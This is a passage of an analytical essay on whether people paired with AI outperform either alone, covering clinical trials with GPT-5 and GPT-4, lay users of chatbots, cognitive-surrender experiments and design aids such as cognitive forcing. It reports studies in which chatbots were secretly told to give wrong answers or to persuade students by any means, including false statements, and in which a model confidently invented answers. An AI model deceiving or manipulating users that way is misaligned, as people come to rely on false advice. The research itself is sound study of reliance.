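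Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, tested 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, on complex written cases. The AI group gave their own diagnoses first, then saw GPT-5's suggestions and could revise. An answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three. Doctors without AI were right 37.2% of the time and doctors with AI 57.5%, while GPT-5 alone was right 77.1% of the time.

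Most of the missing 20 points were lost because the doctors relied on GPT-5 too little. In 178 cases, the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these answers and left 93 wrong. Of the 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after a bad suggestion from GPT-5.

These counts also cap the keep rate at 62%. GPT-5 was right in the 178 cases and in at most 68 of the 69 where the doctor had started out right, for a total of at most 246. The doctors finished with the right answer in at most 153 of those (85 plus 68). At that rate, they would have reached only about 71% accuracy even if they had corrected all of GPT-5's mistakes.

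Bentegeac and colleagues caution that written cases with tidy information and a single diagnosis can't establish whether AI should replace doctors. The wider clinical evidence is also thin. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025. In the studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians working with the AI did not consistently outperform it.

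### Where patients lost the right answer

When the person knows little about the subject, the pair can do even worse compared with the model alone. Bean, Payne and colleagues studied this with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the medical conditions worth considering.

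Each participant played the patient in one or two scenarios. They chose among five courses of action, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted health website. Each group produced 600 responses.

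Given the full scenario, the models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The odds of success were 1.76 times as high for the group without a chatbot. If a third of chatbot users succeeded, for example, that would mean about 47% of the group without one did. The models alone chose the best course of action 56.3% of the time. Their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the group without a chatbot.

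| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a user | User's final answer included one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

In about 26 of every 100 cases, then, the right answer was lost before the model gave it to the user. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 the user began with incomplete information, though in seven of those the user added more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two others described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, the signs of a bleed around the brain. Only one of them mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, and the model advised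 that person to seek emergency care. It advised the other to lie down in a dark room.

At least another 34 correct answers appeared in the conversation but not in the user's final response. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions users listed at the end, 38.7% were correct, so picking at random from the model's suggestions would have been nearly as good.

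Over-trust does not explain most of these losses. In the early ones, users had often not given the model the facts it needed, and in the later ones they passed over a right answer. Some users trusted a wrong suggestion and passed over a right one, and one explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Telling people to trust the model less would not have made them describe the pain more fully, and it might have led them to reject even more right suggestions.

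The experiment therefore gives only partial support for leaving the decision to the model. Taking the final choice away from the user might recover the answers lost at the end of the conversation, but not those lost at the beginning. A real patient has no doctor-written scenario to paste in, so the model depends on what the patient thinks to mention. A model that asked better questions might get more of the facts, as a doctor does. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. Even so, models given the full scenario recommended the wrong course of action in more than 40% of cases.

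All three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether users would benefit or the gap would widen. In the GPT-5 trial, doctors benefited, but a large gap remained.

### When the weaker party still helps

Two recent experiments found synergy even though the people were weaker than the AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 71%, but people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. People also did better with the AI than alone on questions that it could not solve by itself. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) describes question-answering teams of people and more than one AI. People alone got slightly more than a third right, and a randomly chosen AI got a little over half. The teams reached 81.7%, while always picking the best AI on the team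 for each question would have given about 75%.

Only 7.7% of those teams' final answers differed from both AI responses. If the figures cover the same questions, most of those answers must have been right, because a team that only chose between the AIs' responses could not have scored above 75%. The arithmetic supports correcting the AIs sparingly, as these teams did.

The models in both experiments also made plenty of mistakes for people to correct. To break even with a keep rate of 95%, a reviewer needs to repair about 12% of the mistakes made by a model that is 71% accurate, but only about 5% of those made by a model that is right half the time. The experiments show that a weaker partner doesn't always lower the score, but they don't show that people would help a model that is right 98% of the time.

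It can also be hard to know which party is stronger. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) identified 4,609 studies published up to September 2025. According to Bentegeac and colleagues, the review found that language models beat people in only 33% of direct comparisons, and less often when the tasks were more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Many of those models are now out of date, so the share may be higher today. A hospital that wants to apply the rule has to test the current model and its own doctors on the same kind of case, and repeat the test when the model changes.

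### What an accuracy score leaves out

The formula counts all mistakes equally, which can make a useful reviewer look harmful. The earlier reviewer, who spoils 49 right answers in 1,000, might also repair ten of the 20 wrong ones. The review would then lower accuracy by 3.9 percentage points. But if each spoiled answer led to an unnecessary appointment and each repaired one prevented a death, almost anyone would want to keep the reviewer. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about rare but very serious errors. This justifies human review only if people catch them, which an average score can't show.

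Some decisions have no correct answer to check against. Whether to operate on a frail patient depends on how much risk that patient will accept for a chance of a longer life, and the patient has to consent. Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, two of the doctors behind the GPT-4 diagnosis trial, argue that weighing a patient's circumstances, accepting risk and taking responsibility for the outcome must stay with people however accurate AI becomes, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that the American Medical Association also cites human connection and clinical judgement as reasons to keep doctors involved.

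Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, accepts that AI will eventually be able to make sense of a messy real case, which many doctors had thought only people could do. Wachter disagrees with Emanuel and colleagues about how much of a doctor's work lies outside diagnosis and choosing treatment, and whether patients will keep valuing that work.

These are good reasons for a person to decide what happens to the patient, but weaker reasons for that person to rewrite the diagnosis. Doctors already take responsibility for acting on blood tests whose results they don't recalculate. They could treat a model's diagnosis similarly, questioning it when something specific conflicts with it and otherwise focusing on what to do about it. But epocrates notes that regulation and liability still assume a human supervisor, and that there is no payment category for care without a clinician.

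## The case that people stop judging for themselves

The arguments for pairing and for deferring to the stronger party both depend on people forming some view of a model's answer when they read it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, argue that many people don't. If this cognitive surrender is common, the pair does well or badly depending on whether the model is right.

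### Intuition, deliberation and a third system

Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. In the usual account, people first reach an answer by intuition, then deliberate if they notice a conflict or feel unsure.

Shaw and Nave add a System 3, which is reasoning outside the brain, in an AI system. It can help deliberation, for example when a chatbot points out a contradiction that makes someone reconsider a first guess. It can also replace deliberation. Someone who glances at a question and sends it to a chatbot may never feel the doubt that would have started them thinking, and a confident reply gives them little reason to start.

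The theory depends on distinguishing surrender from cognitive offloading, an older term for handing a limited task to a tool. Someone who uses a calculator still decides what to calculate and whether the result makes sense. In cognitive surrender, the person accepts the answer to the whole problem with little or no scrutiny. Asking a model to list every date in the court filing would have been offloading, because the bank analyst would still have had to work out what caused the bankruptcy. Pasting in the model's account of the causes was much closer to surrender. Shaw and Nave also distinguish surrender from automation bias. They see automation bias as a set of specific errors and surrender as a general tendency to stop deliberating.

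People have always taken advice, but Shaw thinks AI differs from a human adviser. In an interview with Wharton Executive Education (2026), Shaw describes AI as available at any time, confident on almost every subject and unlikely to flag a question as outside its expertise. People would be suspicious of a human expert who behaved like that.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses the same distinction to explain why students retained less mathematics when they used generative AI, although calculators and search engines had no such effect. The explanation is plausible, but students also spent less time studying, which could reduce learning whether or not they had surrendered their judgement.

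### What people did when the assistant was secretly wrong

Shaw and Nave tested the theory in three experiments with 1,372 people in total, counting a small online replication. The participants worked on seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

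In Study 1, 121 people worked alone and 238 had a chat window running GPT-4o, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the assistant give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle. Both came with a short explanation.

People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the assistant solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

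That 79.8% overstates the harm. The assistant's wrong answer was the one people tend to think of first, so some of those who followed it would have given it anyway. The drop in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5%, or about 14 per 100 puzzles, is a better measure. If wrong advice did no harm on puzzles where people never asked for it, the whole loss fell on the 53% where they did, which works out to about 27 fewer correct answers per 100 of those puzzles.

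Access to the assistant also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%. Their accuracy rose much less, to about 51% if right and wrong advice were equally common. Confidence was therefore about 20 points too high without the assistant and 26 points too high with it. People who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident.

These results show that people adopted wrong answers, but they give less evidence of how people reached them. Shaw and Nave count following wrong advice as surrender, and rejecting it and then answering correctly as offloading. When people consulted an assistant that was wrong, 73.2% of cases counted as surrender and 19.7% as offloading. In the other 7.1%, people rejected the advice but still got the puzzle wrong. Someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing would count as having surrendered.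 The figures also leave out anyone who copied a right answer without reading the explanation.

### How accurate the assistant has to be

The assistant in Study 1 was right about half the time, but the keep-and-repair formula can extend the results to other assistants. Shaw and Nave did not make this calculation. Using 71.0% as the keep rate and 31.5% as the repair rate, and writing m for the share of puzzles on which the assistant is right, gives

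pair accuracy = 0.71m + 0.315(1 − m) = 0.315 + 0.395m

The pair beats the person alone when its result is above 0.458, which happens when m is above about 36%. It beats the assistant alone when its result is above m, which happens when m is below about 52%.

| Assistant's accuracy | Pair's accuracy | Compared with the person alone (45.8%) | Compared with the assistant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 39% | worse | better |
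| 40% | 47% | better | better |
| 50% | 51% | better | slightly better |
| 70% | 59% | better | worse |
| 95% | 69% | better | much worse |

Synergy is possible only if the assistant's accuracy is between 36% and 52%. Below that range, people would do better alone, and above it, the assistant would. The calculation assumes that the assistant's accuracy doesn't affect how people behave, which is doubtful over a long period because people might consult an accurate assistant more often and stop using an inaccurate one.

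The two rates also include puzzles on which people did not consult the assistant, which affects how the last row of the table should be read. Out of 100 puzzles on which the assistant was right, people asked it about 54 and followed it on 50. To reach 71 correct answers, they must have solved about 21 of the other 46 unaided, which is close to the success rate of people working alone. Of the 29 puzzles they got wrong, they had not asked about roughly 25 and had rejected the assistant's right answer on only four. If the assistant were very accurate, most of the wrong answers in this experiment would come from people not consulting it.

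When people did ask the assistant, they kept 92.7% of its right answers and corrected at most 20.2% of its wrong ones. At those rates, a person working with the assistant could do better than the assistant alone only if the assistant was right on less than about 73% of the puzzles. The 73% figure is rougher than the others because people chose which puzzles to ask about.

### Deadlines, payment and feedback

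If people stop judging for themselves because thinking takes effort, they should do so more under a deadline and less when offered a reward. In Study 2, Shaw and Nave gave some of the 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle and counted a missed deadline as a wrong answer. On one puzzle that participants attempted without the assistant, accuracy was 46.9% with no time limit and 32.6% with the deadline.

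Among people who used the assistant at least twice, the deadline cut accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the advice was right, and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. People under the deadline did far better with right advice than alone, and far worse with wrong advice. But the deadline did not significantly change how well people distinguished right advice from wrong, so most of the drop in accuracy seems to have come from having less time.

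Study 3 had 450 participants. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. This group rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed correct advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were more selective rather than more suspicious of advice in general.

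| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the assistant | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy when the assistant was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy when the assistant was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Range in which the pair would beat both | 31% to 49% | 53% to 71% |

The last row applies the same formula to the new rates. With payment and feedback, people could improve on a more accurate assistant than before, but an assistant also had to be more accurate to help them, because they solved many more puzzles alone. Wrong advice still lowered their scores by almost 19 points. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, because everyone in the group received both.

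### Losing the option of "I don't know"

The puzzles all had answers that a careful person could work out. Often, though, a person can't know the answer, and the best response is to decline to give one. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied whether people still decline when an AI answer is available. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon. They could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know.

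The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, so that the model would invent an answer. They used Step 3.5 Flash, which was wrong almost every time. In the first experiment, people could ask the live model the question. In the later experiments, they saw one of three replies the model had given earlier. Some participants in the last three experiments gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost if they declined to answer.

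| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, live model | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b, stored replies | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, unpaid, advice shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
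| 4, paid, advice shown automatically | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In every version, access to the AI almost eliminated "I don't know" answers. People also gave fewer right answers with the AI than without it. In the unpaid half of Study 3, the share of wrong answers rose by about 47 percentage points, of which about 30 came from fewer "I don't know" answers and the other 17 from fewer right answers.

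Study 2 also asked people how sure they were. Without payment, average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100. Fewer people in that study declined to answer even without the AI, possibly because asking for a confidence rating encouraged them to guess.

Payment made people somewhat more careful. In Study 3, they asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got more of them right. Yet under the payment rule, the average person with the AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about three cents for the average person without it. Anyone who answered "I don't know" to all six would have lost nothing.

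Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would make people more willing to admit ignorance, but that AI advice would weaken this effect. None of the three experiments that tested this prediction supported it. In Study 2, payment had no clear effect on how often people said "I don't know". In Study 3, it raised the rate by nine points without the AI and six with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI had a large effect with or without payment, but it did not stop people from responding to payment.

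Participants in Study 4 saw the advice beside every question, much as search engine users see an AI summary above their results. "I don't know" answers nearly disappeared here too, so the effect occurs even when people don't choose to consult the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond. Their experiments can't distinguish this from trust in the AI, or from a feeling that a mistake matters less when the answer isn't their own.

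### When deferring is sensible

These results may not all show a failure of judgement. People who usually get good answers from a source have reason to accept the next one, and these experiments secretly replaced a good source with a bad one. Shaw and Nave partly agree, writing that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may even be the best policy when the system is statistically better than the person.

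Suppose someone can solve 60% of a set of problems, an assistant can solve 95%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 problems, there will be 38 that only the assistant gets right and three that only the person gets right, so when they disagree, the person should normally go with the assistant. If the assistant is right only half the time, as in the puzzle experiments, the numbers are 20 and 30, and the person should normally keep their own answer. The participants in those experiments could not know at the start which kind of assistant they had.

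Planted errors also make over-reliance look more harmful than it would be with a good assistant. At the rates in Study 1, people who consulted an assistant 1,000 times would accept about 399 wrong answers and reject about 37 right ones if the assistant were right half the time. If it were right 97% of the time, they would accept about 24 wrong answers and reject about 71 right ones.

Studies without planted errors do find under-reliance, as in the trial of GPT-5 with kidney specialists. The question-answering teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* missed 3.9% of their opportunities to gain from correct AI advice, while wrong advice misled them on 1.7% of the questions they had at first answered correctly. People in these studies gave up right answers much less often than the surrender argument would suggest, though the teams' rate rose above 10% when the AIs agreed on the same wrong answer.

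Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that counting accepted mistakes is the wrong way to measure over-reliance, because the count can produce a contradiction. If a person and an AI together do worse than the AI alone, the person apparently relied on it too little. Yet most of their errors may be wrong AI answers that the person accepted, which looks like relying on it too much.

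Guo and colleagues instead start with the cases in which the person and the AI disagree. They define reliance as the share of these cases in which the person follows the AI, and over-reliance as following it more often than an ideal decision-maker with the same information would. They separate two sources of loss. A person may follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, or may follow it about the right number of times but in the wrong cases.

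Payment and feedback in the third puzzle experiment seem to have reduced the second kind of loss. People followed right advice more often than wrong advice by about eight percentage points without them and about 35 with them. But the full method requires collecting each person's own answer before they see the advice. Neither Shaw and Nave nor Marcoccia and colleagues did this, so their experiments can't show how much reliance would have been reasonable.

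Marcoccia and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that people who followed the AI's advice can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. This shows that following the advice hurt people, but whether it was sensible depends on what they had reason to believe at the time. Nobody told them that the AI was unreliable, and they got no feedback that would have shown them. In the paid part of Study 2, people with the AI were 73.5% confident on average, and the payment rule made answering worthwhile above 50%. Answering therefore made sense given what they believed, and their mistake was being so confident.

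Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to judge rather than their ability to do so. The effect of payment is better evidence for this view. When right answers earned money, people asked for advice less often and gave more right answers. Someone who asked only because they expected the advice to be right would have had no reason to ask less often, so at least some people had doubts or knowledge that they did not use when nothing was at stake. The conclusion seems right for part of AI's effect, but it doesn't explain why most people kept following the advice after the stakes rose.

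They also acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers decline as much when the advice is usually correct. If they do, many of them would be replaced by right answers. Current models did much better on these questions than the one in the experiment. By the study's scoring key, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave acceptable answers to five of the six questions and missed only the hardest. A person who copied every answer from either model would have scored far higher than the people who worked alone.

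Deference is harder to defend in the case of the puzzles, because people could test the tempting answer with a little arithmetic. Even someone with good reason to trust an assistant loses little by adding two prices together to check the answer.

### Whether trust follows the record

Deferring to a good source is sound only if people stop when it turns out to be bad. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this with university students. Each student answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for the right answer in all, two or none of the first four discussions. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer.

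| Chatbot's record on the first four questions | Students persuaded on the fifth, with feedback | Students persuaded on the fifth, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Students who learned the correct answer after each conversation trusted the unreliable chatbot less, though it still persuaded most of them. Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no difference. The fifth question was one the student had been unsure about, which made persuasion easier. A later experiment instead used the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. With feedback, a chatbot that had always been right talked 67% of students out of their correct answer, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

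The students could still evaluate an argument to some extent, at least on questions where they felt confident. In the first conversation, before the chatbot had a track record, it persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it was arguing for the truth and 57% when it was not. But hearing weak arguments did not make them trust the next one less.

Jones and colleagues had the chatbot agree with each student on exactly two of the first four questions, however accurate it was, so students without feedback could not learn anything from how often it agreed with them. They also told the chatbot to persuade by any means, including false statements, an instruction ordinary assistants don't have. The experiments therefore don't show that the students ignored evidence a sensible person would have used.

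They do show that people can start with high trust in AI advice before the AI has earned it. Students' trust in a reliable chatbot rose little over the conversations, and their trust in an unreliable one fell only when they received feedback. Jones and colleagues expect such feedback to be rare in everyday use. People mostly ask about things they don't know, and the effects of bad advice about a career or an investment may take years to appear and have many other possible causes.

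## The case that the arrangement of the work decides the result

A bank could get a better memo from the same analyst and the same model by changing how they work together. The analyst could write down possible causes of the bankruptcy before reading the model's list. The program could link each cause to a page of the court filing, or flag the claim about the supplier as doubtful. A colleague could later tell the analyst which causes in earlier memos turned out to be wrong. Some researchers think the lack of such arrangements explains much of the poor record of human-AI pairs. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* makes the milder claim that the value of diagnostic AI may depend on how its output fits into doctors' reasoning as well as on the model's capability.

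The best evidence for this view would come from experiments that change only the arrangement, with the same people and the same model. Such experiments exist, but some of the most encouraging results come from comparisons that also changed other things.

### Feedback in the older experiments

In the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, human–AI pairs did worse on average than the better partner alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this is partly because the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. They reviewed all 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that the typical experiment had a single session of about 30 questions, with no practice and no outcome feedback (telling people the right answer after each question). Only 10 papers included a condition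 with feedback.

| Experiments | Comparisons | Pair against the better of the two (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| With feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations, with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

On a test with a standard deviation of ten points, pairs with explanations but no feedback would score about three points below the better partner. Pairs with both would score about three points above the better partner, though the interval for that estimate includes zero. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

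Berger and colleagues suggest that feedback lets people learn how far to trust the AI's explanations. Someone who is judging whether hotel reviews are fake, for instance, might notice that the AI is usually right when it points to missing details about the room and usually wrong when it points to exclamation marks. They can notice this only if they find out which reviews were fake. In three studies with data on each question, Berger and colleagues found that people gradually learned to follow a better-performing AI, but only when they had informative signals to learn from.

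The pattern is only a correlation. None of the 74 papers compared people with and without feedback on the same task, so the table compares experiments that had different tasks, participants and AI systems. The estimate for explanations with feedback rests on 24 comparisons from at most ten papers, and one or two unusual tasks could have produced it. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the other factors that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, and the direction of the effect never changed. That makes those factors less likely explanations, but an unrecorded difference between the experiments could still explain the pattern.

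The chatbot experiments by Jones and colleagues are better evidence that feedback changes behaviour, because only students who received it lost trust in an unreliable chatbot. But the experiments measured persuasion, not whether a student and chatbot together did better than the chatbot alone. Feedback also has to be accurate and prompt to be useful.

### What the participants were not told

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* that in many experiments, researchers conclude that people are biased without having given them the information needed to find the best answer. An experiment passes their test if a perfectly rational participant could work out the best choice from the information provided. The participant must know the options, how the experimenters score each outcome, and enough about the probabilities to judge which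 outcome is likely.

In one of their examples, people decide whether to book flights with help from an AI that predicts delays and is right 80% of the time. They lose 50 cents for booking a flight that turns out late and the same for passing up one that is on time, but nobody tells them how common delays are. To simplify, suppose the AI is right about 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are late, its predictions of delay are correct 80% of the time, and people should act on them. If only ten flights in 100 are late, the AI flags eight of those and also 18 of the 90 punctual ones. Its predictions of delay are then correct in only 8 cases out of 26, or 31%, and people should book anyway. Following the AI's warning is therefore over-reliance if delays are rare but not if they are common, and the participants cannot tell which is the case.

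Hullman and colleagues checked whether 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, published between 2018 and 2021, gave participants enough information. The test applied to 39 of the studies, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Of these, seven gave enough information in every condition, three did so in some conditions, and 25 did not. The other four described their methods too briefly to tell.

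They also divide a participant's lost points among four causes. The person may start with the wrong expectations, misread the screen, revise their beliefs badly, or make a choice that does not fit those beliefs. Different arrangements should help with different causes. For example, publishing the AI's track record would correct expectations, while a clearer display would reduce misreading.

This criticism affects the explanation of why a pair scored below the AI more than it affects the score itself. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised experiment can show whether AI help raised or lowered accuracy. They deny that it can show people reasoned badly if they lacked the information they needed to reason well. People who use chatbots at work seldom know how often the answers are right either, so experiments that leave this out may resemble real work. Hullman and colleagues would be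 wary of that inference, because people at work have goals and background knowledge that an experiment doesn't reproduce.

### Who answers first

In the GPT-4 trial by Goh and colleagues, giving doctors an ordinary chat window barely changed their scores. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same written cases and scoring but gave GPT-4 detailed instructions for working with a doctor. The doctor and the AI each analysed the case. The system then listed the suggested diagnoses in a table, with who had proposed each one and the evidence for and against it, and invited the doctor to discuss them.

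Seventy American doctors had an hour to work through up to six cases. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other group first answered using ordinary reference sources, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, and then kept or revised those answers.

| Who answered | Average score | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary sources | 75% | First answers from the group that saw the AI second |
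| Doctors who saw the AI second | 82% | Final answers from the same group |
| Doctors who saw the AI first | 85% | Final answers from the other group |
| AI alone | 87% | 30 of the AI's analyses from the AI-first group |

The paper's abstract gives the AI alone 90% instead of 87%, probably because 90% is the median, which the discussion reports as 89.5%, and 87% is the mean. The doctors' scores are means, so 87% is the better comparison. Doctors who saw the AI first finished two points below that, and those who saw it second finished five points below. Neither gap was statistically significant, and neither group showed synergy.

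Everett and colleagues randomised only the order, assigning each small session of doctors to one version or the other, so comparing 82% with 85% is a fair test of order. The doctors who rose from 75% to 82% after seeing the AI might have improved even without it, because they had a second look at the case. The 75% and 85% scores come from randomly assigned groups, but the doctors who scored 75% probably expected a chance to revise and may have put less effort into their first answers.

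No group used GPT-4 without the special instructions, so the trial can't show how much the instructions helped. Everett and colleagues credit the instructions for the improvement over the earlier trial, because the cases were the same and the AI's score on its own was similar. But the doctors were different, and 32% of those in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one.

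Order made little difference to the total score. Doctors who saw the AI first scored 3.0 points higher than those who saw it second (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts a doctor would act on, those who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, which was statistically significant. When doctors saw the AI second, their scores on these parts rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. Seeing the AI first took no longer (631 seconds per case, against 688).

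People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's may defend it even if it is wrong, which counts against the common advice to answer first. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff and colleagues, 2025), doctors tended to stick to the diagnoses they had listed before seeing the AI's suggestions.

The AI can also stick to the doctor's first answer. Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering what the doctor had written. To see whether it did, they took 29 cases from each group and counted how often the AI's list contained all three of a doctor's diagnoses. This happened in 3% of cases when the AI had not seen the doctor's answers and in 48% when it had. For next steps, the figures were 24% and 52%.

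This is unsurprising, because a model told to ignore the doctor's answers still computes its reply from text that contains them. *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a similar weakness. Models averaged 84.8% on text-only questions, but 80.4% when the request included an anchoring cue and 63.7% when it included an appeal to authority.

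A doctor who sees the AI agree will feel more confident, but the agreement is weak evidence if the doctor's answers influenced the AI's. The drift may also keep the AI from suggesting alternatives, which could help explain why this group did worse on final diagnoses and next steps. The trial did not test the obvious remedy, which is to send the AI the case alone, save its analysis, and show it the doctor's answers only in a second request.

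### Making people think before they accept

Designers have tried several other ways to stop people from accepting wrong answers. These methods differ in how they are meant to work and when they take up the person's time.

| Aid | How it is supposed to work | When it takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Answering first | People form a view before the AI can influence it | On every question |
| Forced pause | People think while they wait for the AI's answer | On every question |
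| Stated uncertainty | Wording or colour marks the answers most likely to be wrong | When the AI signals doubt |
| Displayed inconsistency | A contradiction shows people what to check | When there is a contradiction |
| General disclaimer | A reminder makes people more careful | Only if people act on it |

The first two are examples of cognitive forcing, a method doctors had already used to reduce diagnostic errors. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it before chatbots became common. In the study, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

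| Chose the right ingredient to replace | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Questions the AI got right (calculated) | – | about 72% | about 67% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the repair rate, but people still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The last row, which follows from the other two, suggests why: people also rejected more of the AI's right answers. The effect of any such aid on the pair's accuracy is

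change in accuracy = (model error rate × rise in repair rate) − (model accuracy × fall in keep rate)

Here the repair rate rose by 19 points and the keep rate fell by about five, for a net gain of about one point. With the same changes in behaviour, the aid would stop helping once the AI was right more than about 79% of the time, and at 95% it would lower accuracy by almost four points. The five-point fall is a rough estimate, because the published scores are rounded and the overall difference was not statistically significant.

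A 30-second pause on each of 100 questions also adds 50 minutes of waiting. If the pause raised the repair rate by 19 points, people would correct about five more mistakes with the AI used in the experiment, but only about one more with an AI that was right 95% of the time. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three kinds of forcing, so waiting may be no better than clicking a button. People also tended to trust and like a design less when it helped them do better on the AI's mistakes, which could make it hard to keep in use.

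### Signals that point to a doubtful answer

An aid that flags particular answers can save people from having to doubt every answer. The simplest is a phrase that expresses uncertainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people would rely on an answer to a trivia question instead of looking it up. People relied on 4% of answers introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% of those with no claim of certainty, such as "I would answer it's", and 96% of those introduced with "I am certain it's".

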